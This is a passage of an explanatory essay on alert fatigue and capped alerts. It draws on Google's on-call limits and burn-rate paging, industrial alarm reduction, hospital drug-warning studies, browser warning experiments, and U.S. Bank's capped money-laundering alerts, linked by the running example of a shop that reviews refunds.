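Software companies face a similar problem when their services fail at night. A monitoring system sends a *page*, an urgent message, to the on-call engineer. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, limit the number of incidents per shift based on how long each one takes.

Google's *Being On-Call* defines an incident as a group of events and alerts with the same root cause. An engineer needs six hours on average to find the cause, repair the service, write a report and fix the underlying bugs, so a 12-hour shift has room for at most two incidents. A control-room operator working to EEMUA's target could receive 72 alarms in 12 hours, but Google's figure covers all the work that follows an alert. Twenty pages about one broken database would also count as a single incident, although they could wake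 someone 20 times.

If incidents occur independently, a team that averages two per shift will exceed the limit of two in about a third of its shifts. With an average of one per shift, that falls to 8%, and with an average of one every two shifts, to 1.4%. So a team that wants to rarely exceed two should plan for an average of one or fewer. According to *On-Call*, Google also wants these engineers to spend at least half their time on projects, partly so that they can fix the problems that cause pages.

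Under this limit, a third incident still needs an engineer, whereas some banks monitor transactions with caps that discard the extra cases. If a team regularly gets three incidents, it has to make the service more reliable, find more staff or remove pages that didn't need a person. In Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, one of the company's engineers describes the number as a fatigue limit and adds that Google's approach may not suit everyone.

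Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* also restricts pages to problems that can't wait. Engineers should be able to treat every page as urgent, which they can do only a few times a day before they tire. A page should also require some action beyond logging that it happened again. The response should take some thought, because a script can carry out a fixed procedure.

On that last point Google differs from HSE, which says every alarm should have a defined response. Each approach suits its setting. A plant operator may have only minutes to act and may need to send somebody to close a valve by hand, so it helps to decide the steps in advance. When software engineers can write down every step of a response, they can usually automate it. Refunds are closer to the software case. If the clerk always reduces a £240 refund to the £90 the customer paid, the shop could let the system make that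 correction and save the clerk's time for disputed claims.

### Paging on how fast errors use up an allowance

A server that fails to answer one request in 10,000 probably doesn't justify waking anyone. Google's engineers therefore set a target for each service and treat the permitted failures as an *error budget*. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the budget is the remaining 0.1%. The *burn rate* measures how fast failures use up the budget. Datadog, a monitoring company, explains that a 30-day budget lasts exactly 30 days at a burn rate of 1.

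Google's *How to alert on SLOs* (service-level objectives, or targets) suggests starting with two alerts. One goes off when failures use 2% of the error budget within an hour, and the other when they use 5% within six hours.

Suppose an online shop's checkout page gets 10,000 requests an hour, or 7.2 million in 30 days. With a 99.9% target, 7,200 of them are allowed to fail. Two per cent of that is 144, so the first alert goes off if 144 requests fail within an hour, a failure rate of 1.44%. That is 14.4 times the permitted 0.1%, so the burn rate is 14.4, the threshold Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* also gives for this target. At that rate, the whole budget would be gone in 50 hours. The second alert goes off if 360 requests fail within six hours, a burn rate of 6.

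The table shows what happens at different failure rates, assuming steady traffic and no earlier failures.

| Requests that fail | Burn rate | Budget lasts | Time until a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 30 days | no page |
| 0.3% | 3 | 10 days | no page |
| 1% | 10 | 3 days | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 5% | 50 | 14 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100% | 1,000 | 43 minutes | 52 seconds |

Worse failures trigger a page sooner. But at 0.3%, the shop would exceed its monthly allowance without paging anybody. That problem can wait until morning, but somebody needs to see it, so the shop should also have a slower check that creates an ordinary task.

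These alerts also need to stop soon after the problem ends. If the checkout fails completely for two minutes and recovers, the count for the past hour will stay above 144 failures for almost another hour. Splunk therefore also checks a shorter window, one-twelfth as long as the main one, so the one-hour alert can clear once the last five minutes look healthy.

A burn-rate alert compares a process with the failure rate the organisation has decided to tolerate, whereas a control chart compares it with its own past. A poorly chosen target will produce either useless pages or none.

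Burn rates work less well when there are few cases. If the checkout page got only 100 requests an hour, two failures within an hour would be enough to page an engineer. The method also gives every failure equal weight, so a lost £5,000 payment counts the same as a failed £10 payment that the customer successfully retries. A shop would still need a separate trigger for individual cases that could do serious harm. Hourly alerts also don't help with errors that can take weeks to discover, such as wrong refunds.

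### What happens when plants cut alarms

Efforts to reduce alarms often start with the few that sound most frequently. Emerson's target is for the ten most frequent alarms to make up no more than about 5% of the total, and it recommends action if they exceed 20%. In a University of Southern Queensland engineering project, Snelgar measured the alarms at one industrial site, identified the worst over six months, and investigated their causes. Snelgar found improvements that could cut the site's alarm rate by 40%, though this figure is a projection and refers to the number of alarms rather than to safety. A plant with 2,000 alarms a day would still have 1,200 after a 40% cut, more than eight times EEMUA's recommended level.

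Buddaraju cites a 2005 study that comes closer to measuring safety. Operators with a redesigned interface took 41% less time to deal with events such as leaks and equipment failures. Faster responses can prevent accidents, but the improvement may have had little to do with the number of alarms.

Cutting alarms could even make a plant less safe if it removes information that operators rely on. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may require a tenfold cut in alarms, and that organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant. For example, an operator may use a stream of minor pump alarms to follow a start-up, even though none requires a response. In that case, staff should put the information on a display before they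 remove the alarms. They could also replay records of past upsets with the shorter alarm list to check that the operator would still have been warned in time to act on each one.

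## Repeated pop-up warnings in hospitals and web browsers

Alarm-rate targets for plants are based on the number of alarms and don't account for how many were worth answering. Hospital software provides better evidence on that because it records each warning and what the doctor did next. Suppose a doctor orders a painkiller for a patient who already takes a blood thinner. A pop-up warns that the two drugs together can cause bleeding, and the doctor must either change the order or *override* the warning to continue. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%.

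The usual explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, a loose term for responding less to alerts because there are too many of them. But these rates are a problem only if some of the overridden warnings deserved a response.

### What an override rate measures

A doctor who overrides a warning may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. The reason they selected most often was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). The override rate doesn't distinguish a doctor who prescribes both drugs and then monitors the patient carefully from one who never read the warning. It also doesn't show whether the doctors who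 promised to monitor their patients did so.

Many other warnings are false alarms. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that one warning in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the warning wasn't relevant. The warnings' precision was therefore about 9%, close to the 8% of the shop's broad trigger.

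A warning labeled "very severe" may still not be useful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings with that label. Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of two types of blood thinner triggered almost half of all the warnings, so improving the rule for that combination might have helped more than asking doctors to read more carefully.

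Bad overrides can be numerous even when they are a small share of all overrides. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, reports that intensive-care doctors override about 90% of interaction warnings and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Per 1,000 warnings, that is 756 reasonable overrides and 144 questionable ones, compared with 100 warnings that doctors accept. The aim should be to reduce the number of questionable overrides, and a hospital could raise its acceptance rate without doing that.

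### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is *cognitive overload*, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they miss useful alerts among the useless ones. The second is *habituation*, which they call desensitisation, in which clinicians become less responsive to a particular alert each time it appears. A hospital should remove useless alerts if overload is the cause, but could retire old alerts or change how they look if the cause is habituation.

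The study used records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, either by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested set of orders. The table splits the clinicians at the median for each characteristic and shows the share of reminders each half accepted.

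| | Clinicians below the median | Clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients' average number of conditions | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After adjustment for other differences, clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance did not vary measurably with the clinician's number of visits.

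If the 30% drop is a causal effect, adding a reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and a fifth would lower it to 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit.

But these are correlations across clinicians, and nobody assigned the number of reminders at random. Clinicians who get many reminders may have patients with more complicated problems, whom standard advice suits less well. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload theory. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference explains this result, such as having patients who take many medicines. They also cite a review of earlier studies that found no relationship between the number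 of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

A clinician who had overridden a reminder once had an 87.9% chance of overriding it again for the same patient, compared with 51.9% for one who had accepted it the first time. Another possible explanation for this difference is that someone with a good reason to refuse a reminder in March will often have the same reason in June, so refusing again may be the right decision. Ancker and colleagues could not check which of the more than one million alerts clinicians should have accepted. Even so, repeating an alert that somebody has already considered and rejected seems a poor use of their attention.

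Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so the rate had little room to fall further. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept these warnings, perhaps because they have less training in pharmacology, so more of the warnings were new to them.

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders for at least six months each. If habituation occurred, acceptance should have been highest at first and then declined. Only acceptance of the flu-vaccine reminder followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

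Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The monthly averages in Ancker and colleagues' own study could also miss a decline during the first few times a clinician sees a reminder. And a new reminder that looks like hundreds of old ones might get a weak response from the start.

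Doctors describe something that sounds like habituation. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Several said they had read an alert properly at first but later recognised it by its title or colour and cancelled it. One compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some doctors paid attention again after making a mistake, but stopped again when nothing else went wrong. However, some said that even an alert they dismissed quickly could be a useful reminder, so a fast override doesn't always mean that the doctor missed the content.

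Overload and habituation can also occur together. A clerk who sees the same false alarm 50 times a day has too much to read and has learned that this alarm is usually wrong. The shop should probably fix the alarm's trigger before it redesigns the pop-up.

### Removing and ranking alerts

If useless alerts cause people to miss useful ones, removing them should improve the response to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital removed irrelevant alerts and the share of alerts its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The pharmacists may have paid more attention, but removing alerts they always overrode would also lower the share. For example, if they override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even if they read each one as before.

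Measuring what happens to patients or prescriptions is more useful. For *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues surveyed 615 doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital, and about a quarter replied. Of the respondents who prescribed, 81% said there were too many alerts and 55% admitted sometimes dismissing them without checking the content, but 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a serious prescribing error.

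The hospital then removed two types of alert that together interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One noted only that a drug was "powerful". The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with seven or more drugs. Takizawa and colleagues compared the 12 months before the removal with the 12 months after, and they report in their summary that prescribing did not change significantly.

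After the removal, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, and the share with powerful drugs began to fall by about a tenth of a percentage point a month relative to the earlier trend. Both changes were statistically significant. The alert about seven drugs may therefore have had a small effect, though other changes at the hospital could also explain the rise. Takizawa and colleagues saw no harm to patients from the removal. Their study shows that the hospital could remove many interruptions with little apparent harm, but it doesn't show that attention improved, because they did not measure whether doctors responded better to the remaining alerts.

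A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units used a measure closer to safety: how often patients were given high-risk drug combinations. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, tested a system that warned doctors only about combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to it one after another in random order, so each provided data from before and after its switch. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given per 1,000 drug administrations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 18%.

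This is the best evidence that restricting alerts to serious risks can make patients safer. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12% combines the effect of removing poor alerts in those units with the effect of introducing good ones in the other four.

Hospitals can also keep minor alerts but make them less intrusive, a practice called *tiering*. For example, a serious drug interaction might block the order, a moderate one might require a response, and a minor one might appear as a note. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions, but only one tiered its alerts.

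| | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence about attention, because the hospital with tiers used "hard stops" for the most severe alerts, which prevent doctors from continuing with the order. The moderate alerts are a fairer comparison, and their acceptance rate was almost three times as high at the hospital with tiers. The two hospitals had different staff and patients, though, so tiering may not explain the whole difference. A hard stop needs a trigger that is almost never wrong, because the doctor cannot overrule it.

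Hospitals add alerts more readily than they remove them. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, including doctors who receive alerts and members of the committees that approve them. Committee members described pressure to add an alert after a safety incident and a general view that too many alerts were better than too few. One person on the information systems team considered a 20% acceptance rate "really good" and admitted that the hospital had neglected reviews of old alerts. Committees take the blame for missing alerts but don't have to dismiss the ones they request. Reviewing every trigger on a regular schedule would help, as would giving each department a limited number of interruptions to use.

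### One alert for one mistake

A single specific alert can have a large effect. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert for bacterial sinusitis at a Detroit health system with more than 250 outpatient clinics. The health system's guidelines recommend five days of amoxicillin/clavulanate, or of doxycycline for patients with a penicillin-type allergy. If a doctor signed an order for another antibiotic or a longer course, a pop-up stated the recommendation and offered both treatments as ready-made five-day prescriptions. The doctor could choose one or select "alternative antibiotic is required" and keep the original order.

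Boettcher and colleagues compared April to August 2024, when the software recorded each time the alert would have appeared but didn't show it, with the same months of 2025, when it showed the alert. The share of patients who received the recommended treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to respond to the alert. To check whether sinusitis care had improved in general, the researchers also measured the use of supportive treatments such as saline spray, which the alert didn't mention. That rose only from 66% to 71%, which makes the alert a more likely cause of the improvement.

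The study compared prescribing before and after the alert was introduced, without a group of clinics that never received it, so something else could have changed antibiotic prescribing between the two years. It also did not adjust for differences between patients. Even with the alert, 70 per cent of patients didn't get the recommended treatment. The alert addressed only which antibiotic to use and for how long, not the more important decision of whether to prescribe one at all. Most patients diagnosed with acute sinusitis don't need an antibiotic.

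The alert would have appeared 3,137 times in the 2024 period and did appear 3,037 times in 2025. If the number of patients was similar, doctors' first choices had hardly changed, and the alert worked mainly by correcting those choices at signing. The 2025 total comes to about 25 alerts a day, or roughly one per clinic every ten days. Few doctors would have seen the alert often enough to get tired of it.

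A randomised trial of another rare alert found an even larger effect. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested an alert about HbA1c, a blood test used to monitor diabetes. Repeating the test within 30 days is rarely useful. When a doctor at one of three Los Angeles hospitals started to order a repeat, the software randomly assigned the patient to the alert or to no alert. The alert gave the date and result of the last test, advised against a repeat, and removed the new order unless the doctor chose to keep it.

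Doctors went on to order the test for 18 of 172 patients with the alert (10%) and 104 of 161 without it (65%). Random assignment rules out most other explanations for the difference. But the alert both provided information and changed the default, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A doctor who ignored the text and closed the window might still have left the order cancelled.

The trial also provides little evidence about habituation, because 201 of the 249 doctors and other clinicians had only one eligible patient during the three months. That is a good reason to make alerts rare, but the trial gives no reason to expect the same effect from an alert that appears 50 times a day.

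### What browser experiments add

Browser makers can test warnings on far more people than a hospital can. When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks the site's certificate, which confirms that the connection goes to that site. If the check fails, the browser warns the user. The cause might be an attacker intercepting the connection, but it is often something harmless, such as an expired certificate.

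In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only a third of Firefox's. They continued past less than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malicious software and fake websites. People therefore heed some security warnings, and their response depends on the type of warning and how the browser presents it.

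Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, studied why users continued past warnings more often in Chrome than in Firefox. They tested six alternative warnings in Chrome over about 130,000 views. When Chrome showed a copy of Firefox's warning, the share of users who continued fell from about 68% to 56%. Adding pictures, such as one of a policeman, made little difference. The design of the warning therefore explained only part of the gap between the browsers.

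In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote Chrome's SSL warning to make it easier to understand. They described the risk in simple language, gave users a prominent button to return to safety, and put the option to continue behind a less noticeable link. In surveys, people still didn't understand the warning well, and the researchers acknowledged that they had failed at that goal. Yet the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers credited "opinionated design", which uses visual cues to steer people towards the safer choice.

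That is a good result for a browser, where turning back is usually safe and most users can't investigate a certificate. It is less reassuring for exception-based review, where the organisation wants a person's judgment. If the shop made "reject refund" a large blue button and hid "approve" behind a link, the clerk would probably reject more refunds, including correct ones. The number of wrong refunds might fall even though the clerk examined no more requests than before.

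Browser researchers have measured habituation more directly than Ancker and colleagues could. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people repeated security warnings while a scanner recorded changes in blood flow in their brains. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. The drop was much smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. Less visual processing doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, since people need less effort to recognise something familiar.

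Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore also looked at behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In one experiment, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined but partly recovered overnight. In another, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings changed in appearance.

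Given these experiments, it is hard to conclude from six hospital reminders that habituation doesn't occur. The experiments also suggest that a break from an alert can restore some attention, although a night's rest did not restore all of it. Changing an alert's appearance is a limited remedy, because it draws attention to false alarms as well as real ones. If eleven in twelve alerts are wrong, a clerk who notices every one will still learn that most are wrong.

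A browser can also avoid repeating a question the user has already answered. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, tested six rules for how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. Chrome adopted a one-week limit, which spares people repeated warnings about the same site but doesn't make a mistake permanent. A hospital could apply the same idea to repeated reminders, and the shop could remember that a clerk approved an unusual delivery address. The system should ask again sooner if the facts change, for example if the next refund to that address is ten times as large.

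### Asking people to justify an override

Some systems ask people to explain why they are ignoring a warning. This takes more effort than clicking a button and leaves a record that others can check. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested this approach in a randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections, many of which antibiotics can't treat.

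*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot of the prompt, which summarised the guideline for the patient's diagnosis and asked the clinician to type a justification for the antibiotic. Other clinicians would see the justification in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would state that no justification was given. If the clinician cancelled the antibiotic, neither a justification nor this note went into the record. The prompt didn't appear for patients with certain chronic conditions, such as heart failure, because the guidelines didn't apply to them.

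The pilot found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a halving or a doubling of the odds of an antibiotic prescription. In the larger trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by seven percentage points more with the prompt than in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1 points), according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review that covers both trials.

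The prompts didn't create much of a lasting habit, and much of their benefit disappeared after they stopped. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the clinicians for another 12 months. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among those who had received the prompt, while it fell from about 14% to 12% in the control clinics. The gap between the groups shrank from about eight percentage points to two.

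Choosing a reason from a menu is a much weaker requirement. The Saudi doctors had to select reasons and still overrode 92% of warnings. A junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues said that nobody had explained how to respond to some alerts: "So you just choose something that makes sense". Reasons chosen this way are guesses, so they don't show that a doctor reviewed the warning carefully.

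Unlike a menu, the antibiotic prompt stated the guideline, required an explanation in the clinician's own words and made it visible to colleagues. The trial tested these features together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Requiring an explanation can also discourage people from overriding a warning when they should. If a clerk must write a paragraph to reject the system's recommendation but can approve it with one click, time pressure favours approval. An organisation that wants independent judgment should make both choices equally easy, or ask for a short reason for both.

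### What a stated reason needs to contain

A useful reason should include what triggered the warning, what may happen if the person goes ahead, and what they can do instead. For the shop's £240 refund on a £90 payment, the message could end with "You can reduce the refund to £90 or ask for a receipt."

A trial of two heart-failure alerts gives this some support. Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021, *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*) randomly assigned 28 primary-care clinics to either an alert that came with the records software or one the researchers had developed with clinicians and patients. Both alerts appeared when a patient with a weakened heart wasn't taking a beta-blocker, a recommended type of drug.

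The standard alert said that the patient had heart failure and should have a beta-blocker, and gave the latest measurement of how well the heart was pumping. The redesigned one added recent blood pressure and heart rate, a note that the drug helps patients live longer, and a list of readings that called for caution. It also answered a likely objection by explaining that asthma doesn't rule out the treatment. Clinicians could prepare an order within the redesigned alert, whereas the standard one sent them to another screen.

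The redesigned alert led to a prescription in 15 of 106 cases (14%). The standard alert led to none in 59, so the researchers stopped the trial early. With so few alerts, the standard alert's true success rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The redesigned alert had no "dismiss" button either, and the easiest way to close it was to click "accept", which prepared an order for a beta-blocker. Two clinicians ordered the drug by mistake, and the pharmacy processed the prescriptions, although neither patient collected them. Trinkley and colleagues left these two orders out of the 14%, but they show the danger of making "accept" the easiest way to close an alert. In an approval dialog for an AI tool, the same design would lead users to approve actions they hadn't meant to allow.

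The table compares what the tested warnings told people.

| Warning | What set it off | What may happen | What the person can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusitis | Implied by the recommended treatment | Not stated | Sign a ready-made prescription | Recommended treatment rose from 7% to 30% |
| Repeat HbA1c test | Date and result of the last test | Not stated | Leave the order cancelled | 10% ordered the test, against 65% without the alert |
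| Heart failure, standard | Diagnosis and one measurement | Not stated | Open another screen | No prescriptions from 59 alerts |
| Heart failure, redesigned | Diagnosis and several measurements | Patients live longer with the drug | Prepare an order in the alert | 15 prescriptions from 106 alerts |
| Chrome certificate, 2015 | The connection isn't private | Attackers may steal information | Click a prominent button to go back | Nearly 30 points more users turned back |

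All four warnings that changed behaviour made the recommended action easy. Two of them worked without stating a consequence, perhaps because doctors already know why they should avoid unnecessary tests and antibiotics. The standard heart-failure alert gave a correct reason but no easy way to act on it, and had no measurable effect. The evidence is therefore strongest for including a ready-made action, although none of these studies changed only one element at a time.

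The case for stating the trigger and the consequence in an alert rests more on what reviewers need than on experiments. The doctors Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted alerts that brought up the relevant order, and complained about alerts that didn't reflect what was already in the record. For example, if an old entry listed itching from an opioid as an allergy, the same warning would appear with every new opioid order. If the alert named that entry as its source, the doctor could correct the record and prevent the next false alarm.

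The guidance on timing is also mainly design advice. Newton and colleagues heard that doctors quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they have opened it to do something else. The sinusitis and HbA1c alerts appeared while the doctor was ordering the treatment or test, when the order was easiest to change. But the redesigned heart-failure alert appeared when the chart opened and still changed some prescriptions. Nobody in these studies tested the same alert at both moments, though a hospital or the shop could do so with a simple experiment.

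## Capped alerts in bank monitoring

Hospital software records every warning that a doctor overrides, so researchers can check later which ones mattered. If an organisation caps the number of alerts, the cases beyond the cap may leave no record. U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, capped its money-laundering alerts for about ten years. Legal documents from 2018 describe in unusual detail how the caps worked and what the bank missed.

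### From scores to suspicious activity reports

Money launderers move the proceeds of crime through ordinary accounts to disguise where the money came from. American banks have to look for this and report it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described U.S. Bank's monitoring in a *Statement of Facts* that the bank's parent company accepted as true. From 2004 the bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace, which raised alerts in two ways. A tool called Security Blanket scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. Rules called queries, which the bank began adding in 2005, checked for particular signs of suspicious activity.

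Each alert was meant to go to an investigator, who examined the account and could ask the customer's branch for an explanation. If transactions totaling $5,000 or more still looked criminal, or had no apparent lawful purpose, the bank had to file a *suspicious activity report* with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. FinCEN makes these reports available to law enforcement. Because a report records a suspicion rather than a proven crime, the share of alerts that lead to reports is only a rough measure of precision.

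According to the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), most payment firms check transactions afterwards so that legitimate payments don't wait while someone looks into an alert. The money has often moved before anyone investigates, so this monitoring is more like an audit prompted by an alert than like the refund shop, where the payment waits for the clerk.

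### A fixed score or a fixed number

A bank can turn scores into alerts in two ways. It can review every customer above a fixed score, so the number of alerts rises and falls with the amount of suspicious activity. Or it can review a fixed number of the highest-scoring customers each month, so the cut-off score changes from month to month. The second method makes staffing easy to plan, but whether a customer is reviewed then depends on how suspicious the other customers look.

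Suppose a bank has 50,000 customers, and 1% of them score 80 or more each month. Customers with higher scores are more likely to need a report: 40% of those at 90 or above, 20% of those from 85 to 89, and 10% of those from 80 to 84. The bank reviews up to 500 customers a month, which is enough at first to cover everyone who scores 80 or more. The bank then grows, with the same mix of customers, but keeps the limit at 500.

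| | 50,000 customers | 100,000 customers | 200,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers scoring 80 or more | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, customers who need a report | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Alerts reviewed | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lowest score that raises an alert | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Reports filed | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Reports missed | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Precision | 20% | 30% | 40% |

By the time the bank has quadrupled in size, it misses half of the cases that need a report. Yet precision has doubled, and the investigators file twice as many reports without any extra work. A manager who saw only those two figures would think that the limit was a success. (The example assumes that a quarter of the customers scoring 80 or more score at least 90, and another quarter score from 85 to 89.)

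A fixed threshold of 80 would have caught all 400 but required four times as many reviews. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a badly chosen one can miss as much as a cap does. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that growth creates extra work that managers can see and have to deal with.

### How U.S. Bank set its limits

U.S. Bank set a fixed limit on alerts, on the recommendation of the company that sold it SearchSpace. It reviewed up to 1,500 Security Blanket alerts a month in 2004 but only 500 by 2009, even though the bank had grown. In internal memos, staff usually justified the cuts by pointing out that Queries were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would be a good reason to move investigators from Security Blanket to Queries, but the bank also capped alerts from the six of its 22 Queries that typically produced the most.

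For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It had 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. As early as 2005, staff wrote that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and listed this as a risk.

For some Queries on wire transfers, the bank let the software raise alerts and then chose which ones to investigate. The report for June 2013 listed more than 57,000 customers, some of whom may have appeared twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

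The bank also suppressed new Query alerts on an account for 90 days after an alert, no matter how suspicious the activity became and whether or not the first alert had led to a report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the number of "productive" alerts lost to this rule at about 6,888, based on a review of three sample Queries. The *Complaint* (2018) by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts it at up to 6,000 for 2013, also based on three Queries. Several of these alerts may have concerned the same customer, so the number of missed reports was probably lower.

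Suppressing repeat alerts makes sense when nothing has changed, as with a hospital reminder that a clinician has already considered and rejected. In a bank, though, repetition can be evidence, because a dozen odd transfers may be harder to explain innocently than one. A safer rule would have allowed a new alert whenever the account's score rose or a different Query matched.

In 2012 a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered staff to stop limiting the number of Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 they replaced the fixed number with score thresholds, but they had chosen those thresholds to produce about 500 alerts a month, a target based on the old cap. The monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610.

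Factory engineers also work backwards to set their control limits, but they can calculate how long a fault would go unnoticed. U.S. Bank needed a similar estimate of what its thresholds missed, but it had given up its best source for that estimate the year before.

### Sampling below the limit

From at least 2007, the bank had used *below-threshold sampling* on several Queries. Investigators reviewed some cases that had just missed the cut-off and counted how many led to a report. If almost none did, the cut-off was probably low enough, but if many did, the bank was ignoring cases that deserved a review.

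In December 2009, the officer then in charge of the programme told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such cases had led to a report. His memo gave this as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported rates of 30% to 80% over the past year for the four Queries that the bank sampled. FinCEN gives an average of 50% for the same period. Both can be right, since 30% to 80% appears to be the range across Queries.

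A rate of 50% means that half the cases the bank had decided to ignore would have led to a report. In the refund shop, which sends scores of 60 and above to the clerk, this would be like finding that half of the refunds scoring 59 were wrong. This rate is more useful for setting a threshold than the precision of the alerts above it, because it predicts what investigators would find if the threshold were slightly lower.

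The bank's samples don't predict what reviewers would find far below the cut-off, because the bank took them from close to it, where suspicious cases should be most common, and from only four Queries. A consultant who sampled the bank's ignored cases in 2014 found lower rates, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2018). The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of 68 accounts below the Query limits (38%) and in 21 of 97 below the Security Blanket limit (22%).

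To estimate the total number of misses, a bank needs a random sample of everything it ignores. In the invented example, the largest bank leaves 1,500 customers scoring from 80 to 89 unreviewed each month, and 200 of them need a report. If it reviewed a random 60, it would find about eight who need a report. It could then estimate that it was missing 200 reports a month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 360. That range is wide, but even the low end would show that the bank was missing a serious number of reports because of the limit. The sample would add only 12% to the bank's reviews.

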